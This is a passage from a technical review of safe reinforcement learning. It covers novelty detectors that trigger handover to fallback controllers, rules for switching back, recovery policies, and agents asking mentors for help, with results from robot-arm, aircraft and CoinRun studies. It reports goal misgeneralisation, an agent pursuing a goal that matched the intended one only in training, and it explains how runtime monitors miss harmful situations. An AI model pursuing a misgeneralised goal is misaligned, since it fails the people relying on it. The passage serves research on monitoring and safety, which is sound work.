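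Every trigger improved on Pensieve's worst, average and median results over the 30 mismatched pairs of conditions. The novelty detector had the best worst-case and average results. The trigger based on disagreement among agents had a lower average than random choices. Rotman and colleagues suggest that separately trained agents learn different good policies and so disagree even in familiar conditions, which forces the designer to choose a lenient threshold.

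A strict safety target can cause a fallback controller to run in most episodes. In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, a conventional optimisation program takes over a power network from the learned controller when its uncertainty is high. With a threshold meant to miss at most 10% of critical states, the program ran in 75.8% of test episodes and removed 94.0% of the learned controller's extra cost from violated limits in critical states.

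### Harmful and harmless novelty

The handover rule depends on the probability of harm, but a novelty detector measures unfamiliarity. Haider and colleagues tested how much the two differ, using the robot arm that picks up a box.

They say a situation could be unknown to an agent because the environment has changed since training, the agent explored too little, or the network learned badly. Their experiments cover the first cause. Besides the strict rule that everything unseen is unknown, they list seven ways to judge whether a situation resembles training: by single states, whole trajectories, the process that generates the data, the context, the meaning of the scene, the expected future reward, or the task. They built one detector for each of the first three. The first measures the distance to the nearest recorded state, the second is a recurrent network that predicts several states ahead,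 and the third, PEDM, predicts the next state.

The frozen policy ran for 100 episodes in each of five altered environments, with each detector's threshold set so that about 1% of clean steps exceeded it. Counting every step of an altered episode as unknown made the detectors look equally good, with average AUROCs of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.90.

They then looked at harm, which they defined as the box falling to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 centimetres. The fallback was to freeze the arm. To find the last step at which freezing would have prevented the drop, they replayed each harmful episode from the same start and froze the arm one step before the drop, then two steps before, and so on until the drop no longer happened. A warning counted only if it came before that step. The table lists the results for the nearest-state detector, the recurrent network and PEDM, in that order.

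| Change | Episodes with a harmful drop | Drops that freezing could prevent | Harmful drops with a timely warning | Harmless episodes with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 51 | 83% / 94% / 98% | 100% / 98% / 98% |
| Box 20 times heavier | 30 | 30 | 10% / 13% / 43% | 40% / 54% / 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 58% / 69% / 81% | 97% / 97% / 98% |
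| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 92% / 67% / 75% | 86% / 70% / 52% |
| Box that moves by itself | 68 | 27 | 18% / 32% / 29% | 100% / 100% / 100% |

By this measure, PEDM did best on average, with timely warnings for 65% of drops, compared with 55% for the recurrent network and 52% for the nearest-state detector. The first measure was misleading for the heavy box, where all three AUROCs were between 0.76 and 0.78 but PEDM gave about four times as many timely warnings as the nearest-state detector. A heavy box can be detected only from the dynamics, whereas a box near the edge is in an unusual place from the start, so the best detector depends on which unknowns the designer expects.

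None of the detectors was good at separating harmful from harmless novelty. With the box near the edge, the nearest-state detector gave timely warnings of 11 drops but also flagged about 76 of the 88 harmless episodes. About 13% of those alarms came before a drop, and 12% of all episodes in that test had one, so an alarm was almost no help in predicting a drop. The rates in the table come only from altered episodes, so they leave out the false alarms that clean episodes would add in normal use.

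Task success was also a poor guide to harm. The arm delivered the heavy box in 82 of 100 episodes and dropped it harmfully in 30, so at least 12 successful episodes included a harmful drop.

With the moving box, the fallback of freezing the arm could prevent only 27 of the 68 drops, probably because the box keeps moving whatever the arm does. Even a perfect detector would therefore have prevented only 40% of the drops, and a fallback that caught the box might have helped more than a better detector.

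### Keeping a fallback within reach

When freezing could prevent a drop, the arm had to stop 10 to 20 steps beforehand on average, depending on the change. If a fault leads to a drop 30 steps later and the arm must freeze 19 steps before the drop, the detector has 11 steps to raise the alarm, minus any delay in switching.

A designer can protect this margin by handing control to the fallback before the tilt is too large for it to correct at full strength. *Learning When to Act* (2026) pairs a learned policy with a simple controller that pushes back in proportion to the tilt. If the motor can push with at most 10 newtons and the controller's gain is 50 newtons per radian, the motor reaches its maximum at 0.2 radians, so the handover has to happen at a smaller angle, while the motor still has force in reserve.

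Other methods check at every decision whether the fallback would still work. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews one called gatekeeper, which simulates running the policy a little longer and then switching to the fallback. It lets the policy continue only if at least one such delayed switch is safe. This check depends on a correct dynamics model and state estimate, and an anomaly can make either one wrong.

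*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) addresses what a robot should do when its state estimate becomes unreliable. The robot uses a neural network to interpret camera images, and its fallback must work without that network. The method uses model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out the first step of the plan. At every step, the controller plans both a normal route and an escape route, which must end in a *recovery set*, a group of states in which the robot can stay safe using only its remaining sensors. Both routes begin with the same action, so the escape route is still available if the cameras fail at the next step.

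In one simulation, a drone crosses a road and may land anywhere except on it. The controller keeps a landing spot on the near side within reach, then slows down and crosses only once it finds a plan that can reach the far side. A simpler controller flew normally, looked for an escape only after its vision failed, and came down on the road.

Sinha and colleagues also simulated an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. The network had learned from 40,000 images, all from clear mornings, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. To set the alarm threshold, they ran 100 trials in mixed weather and recorded the anomaly score when the network's error first became too large. Using one score per run avoids the problem of dependent steps. The resulting guarantee rests on examples of real faults, unlike the one that Prashant and colleagues claim. Limiting missed faults to 5% takes at least 20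 such examples, and the guarantee weakens if conditions differ from those in the trials.

In 900 further runs, false alarms were close to zero even at a 5% risk of missing a fault. At a 10% risk, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of the runs that the monitor stopped would otherwise have failed. In most of the other stopped runs, the network probably made real estimation errors that would have done no harm. The results come from a simulator, and the drone tests assumed a perfect monitor.

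### Switching back

Once the fallback is in control, the system needs a rule for returning control to the policy. With a single threshold, a score that hovers around it makes the system switch back and forth. For example, with a threshold of 1 and scores of 0.9, 1.1, 0.95, 1.05, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, the system switches four times. If the fallback takes over above 1 and returns control only below 0.5, the system switches twice. Engineers call this use of two thresholds *hysteresis*.

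*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) applies the idea to the state of the system instead of an anomaly score. Let $V(x)$ measure how far state $x$ is from the point where the safe controller settles, and suppose that this controller can recover from any state with $V(x) \le c$. The high-performance controller gets control back only when

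$$V(x) \le \alpha c, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

Because $V$ is quadratic, $\alpha = 0.25$ means the state must be within half the distance to the boundary.

Another option is a minimum time between switches. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) adds one because a low chance of switching at each step still allows bursts of rapid switching. If these bursts keep recurring, the state can grow without limit even when every controller is stable on its own. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) has the learning agent follow an expert for several steps, then imposes a cooldown before it can ask again. Rotman and colleagues hand over control only after several alarms in a row.

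A detector that learned what is normal from the policy's clean episodes may also score the fallback's movements as novel, which keeps the score high and prevents the policy from regaining control. A detector that scores transitions should have less of this problem, since the dynamics do not depend on which controller is acting. Sinha and colleagues avoid the problem because their system does not return to normal operation after an alarm. That is fine for an aircraft stopped on a runway but a drawback for a delivery drone.

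### Recovery policies and further learning

A recovery policy only has to return the agent to familiar states, so it can learn from fewer examples than the main policy. *SEVI* (2026) uses epistemic uncertainty to trigger the handover to its recovery policy. That policy learns from 150 remotely steered recoveries for each simulated task and 200 for a real robot that inserts a USB plug. *Back to the Manifold* (2022) tested recovery by moving a robot to a random position. A policy trained by imitation could behave randomly there, but with the recovery policy the robot always returned to familiar states and usually finished its task.

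The recovery policy can also encounter states it cannot handle. *Recovery RL* (2020) found that in most tasks the recovery policy was already in control when the agent broke a safety limit, so an alarm alone would not have prevented the violation. *SafeExplorer* (2026) notes that tests can miss this weakness because designers choose the starting states, while a learning policy may lead the robot into harder ones. In its tests, the chosen starting positions were all face-up, but a robot can also land face-down.

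If no recovery policy exists, the agent can try to learn one on the spot. *SeRO* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2023) trained four simulated robots for a million steps each and then placed them upside down or flat on the floor. Training had never included these positions, because every episode ended when the robot fell. The average return dropped from 11,896 to −635 for HalfCheetah, a running robot, and from 5,555 to about 1 for Ant, a four-legged robot.

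Further training on the original reward did not help. The Ant, for example, learned to move along without turning over. Kim and colleagues instead reward the robot for reducing its own uncertainty while it is in unfamiliar states. They measure how much each of the policy's features varies under Monte Carlo dropout, scale each variance to a number $u_i$ between 0 and 1, and combine the results:

$$d = \frac{\sum_i u_i^2}{\sum_i u_i}.$$

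Because of the squares, one uncertain feature still raises $d$ substantially when the other features are certain. For the values 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the plain average is 0.3 but $d$ is 0.7. The reward is $-d$, computed from a frozen copy of the original policy so that it doesn't shrink simply because the robot is learning. A second term keeps the new policy close to the old one in familiar states, so the robot does not forget how to walk.

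All four robots learned to right themselves and regained roughly their original performance. A version that gave zero reward in unfamiliar states, instead of the uncertainty reward, never got HalfCheetah back on its feet. The result is more encouraging than the earlier evidence on dropout, perhaps because being upside down is an extreme change. But the robots thrashed about for thousands of steps before recovering, which could damage real hardware. Kim and colleagues also included only positions from which recovery was physically possible.

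*You Only Live Once* (2022) similarly reports that agents given a single attempt drifted in unfamiliar states under ordinary further training, while a reward for returning to the states in their earlier data guided them back to the task. *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) leaves the original controller unchanged and adds a small learned correction for each recognised kind of change. This protects the original behaviour but provides no suitable correction for unknown kinds of change.

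### Asking a mentor

An agent can avoid much of this difficulty by asking for help at the right time. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. The coin was always at the far right of the level during training but could be anywhere in the test, and the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the agent has learned a goal that matches the intended one only in training. A second agent, trained on the test levels, acted as the mentor, choosing the action whenever the first agent asked.

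Trinh and colleagues compared triggers over 1,000 levels, with the agent asking equally often under each. Five triggers used the policy's own confidence, for example the entropy of its action probabilities. All five beat never asking, but the agent usually asked only after it had missed the coin and reached the wall. Two other triggers used Deep SVDD, a novelty detector that trains a network to map normal inputs into a small sphere and scores new inputs by their distance from its centre. Deep SVDD clearly beat the confidence triggers when it ran on the agent's features, but barely beat them when it ran on the raw images.

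None of these triggers beat random requests, which did significantly better than the confidence triggers and about as well as Deep SVDD on features. This is probably because random requests are spread over the whole level, so some come before the agent has passed the coin. Deep SVDD on features also triggered requests throughout the level, but they were unrelated to the coin's position.

To see what a good trigger could achieve, Trinh and colleagues trained one directly on the test levels, which a designer could not do in practice. Given the raw images, it asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. Given only the agent's features, it learned to ask near ledges instead. The features apparently did not represent the coin, because the agent could succeed in training by running right. This simple case of the generalisation–detection dilemma left the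 agent unable to ask for help with the coin, the only thing that had changed.

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, extended the comparison to 19 environments in a benchmark called YRC-Bench, which covers grid worlds, video games and simulated robot arms. The agent can hand control to an expert and take it back, but it never meets the expert during training. Each step of expert control costs

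$$\alpha\,\frac{\bar G}{\bar L},$$

where $\bar G$ is the expert's average return, $\bar L$ is its average episode length, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. If the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps and $\alpha = 0.4$, each step of help costs 0.04 points, and a full episode of help costs 4. The benchmark averages performance over several values of $\alpha$, since the price of help varies between applications.

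No method was best in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and asking the expert at random was among the strongest. Triggers based on the policy's confidence significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments. All of these methods fell well short of triggers trained with access to the expert and the test conditions. The triggers trained with that access worked better with raw observations than without them in 15 of the 19 environments, which suggests that the observations contain useful evidence the standard triggers don't use.

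Novelty scores were not the best trigger for asking in either study. However, both tested only one novelty detector, which judges one input at a time, and neither tried a detector based on the dynamics. In the video-streaming results, by contrast, novelty detection was the safest trigger. This may be because a change in network speed directly affects how well Pensieve performs, while the coin is a tiny detail in the image. The mentors in both mentor studies were programs that always answered at once. A person would need time to understand the situation and might get tired of being asked.

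Work from 2026 uses both approaches. In *When to ASK*, an agent consults a language model only when its dropout uncertainty is high, so the quality of that score limits how well it can time its requests. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* instead trains a separate policy to decide when to ask, without a novelty score. The policy considers the robot's progress on an exploration task and how much earlier interventions helped, so it can learn that some kinds of novelty don't justify asking a person for help.
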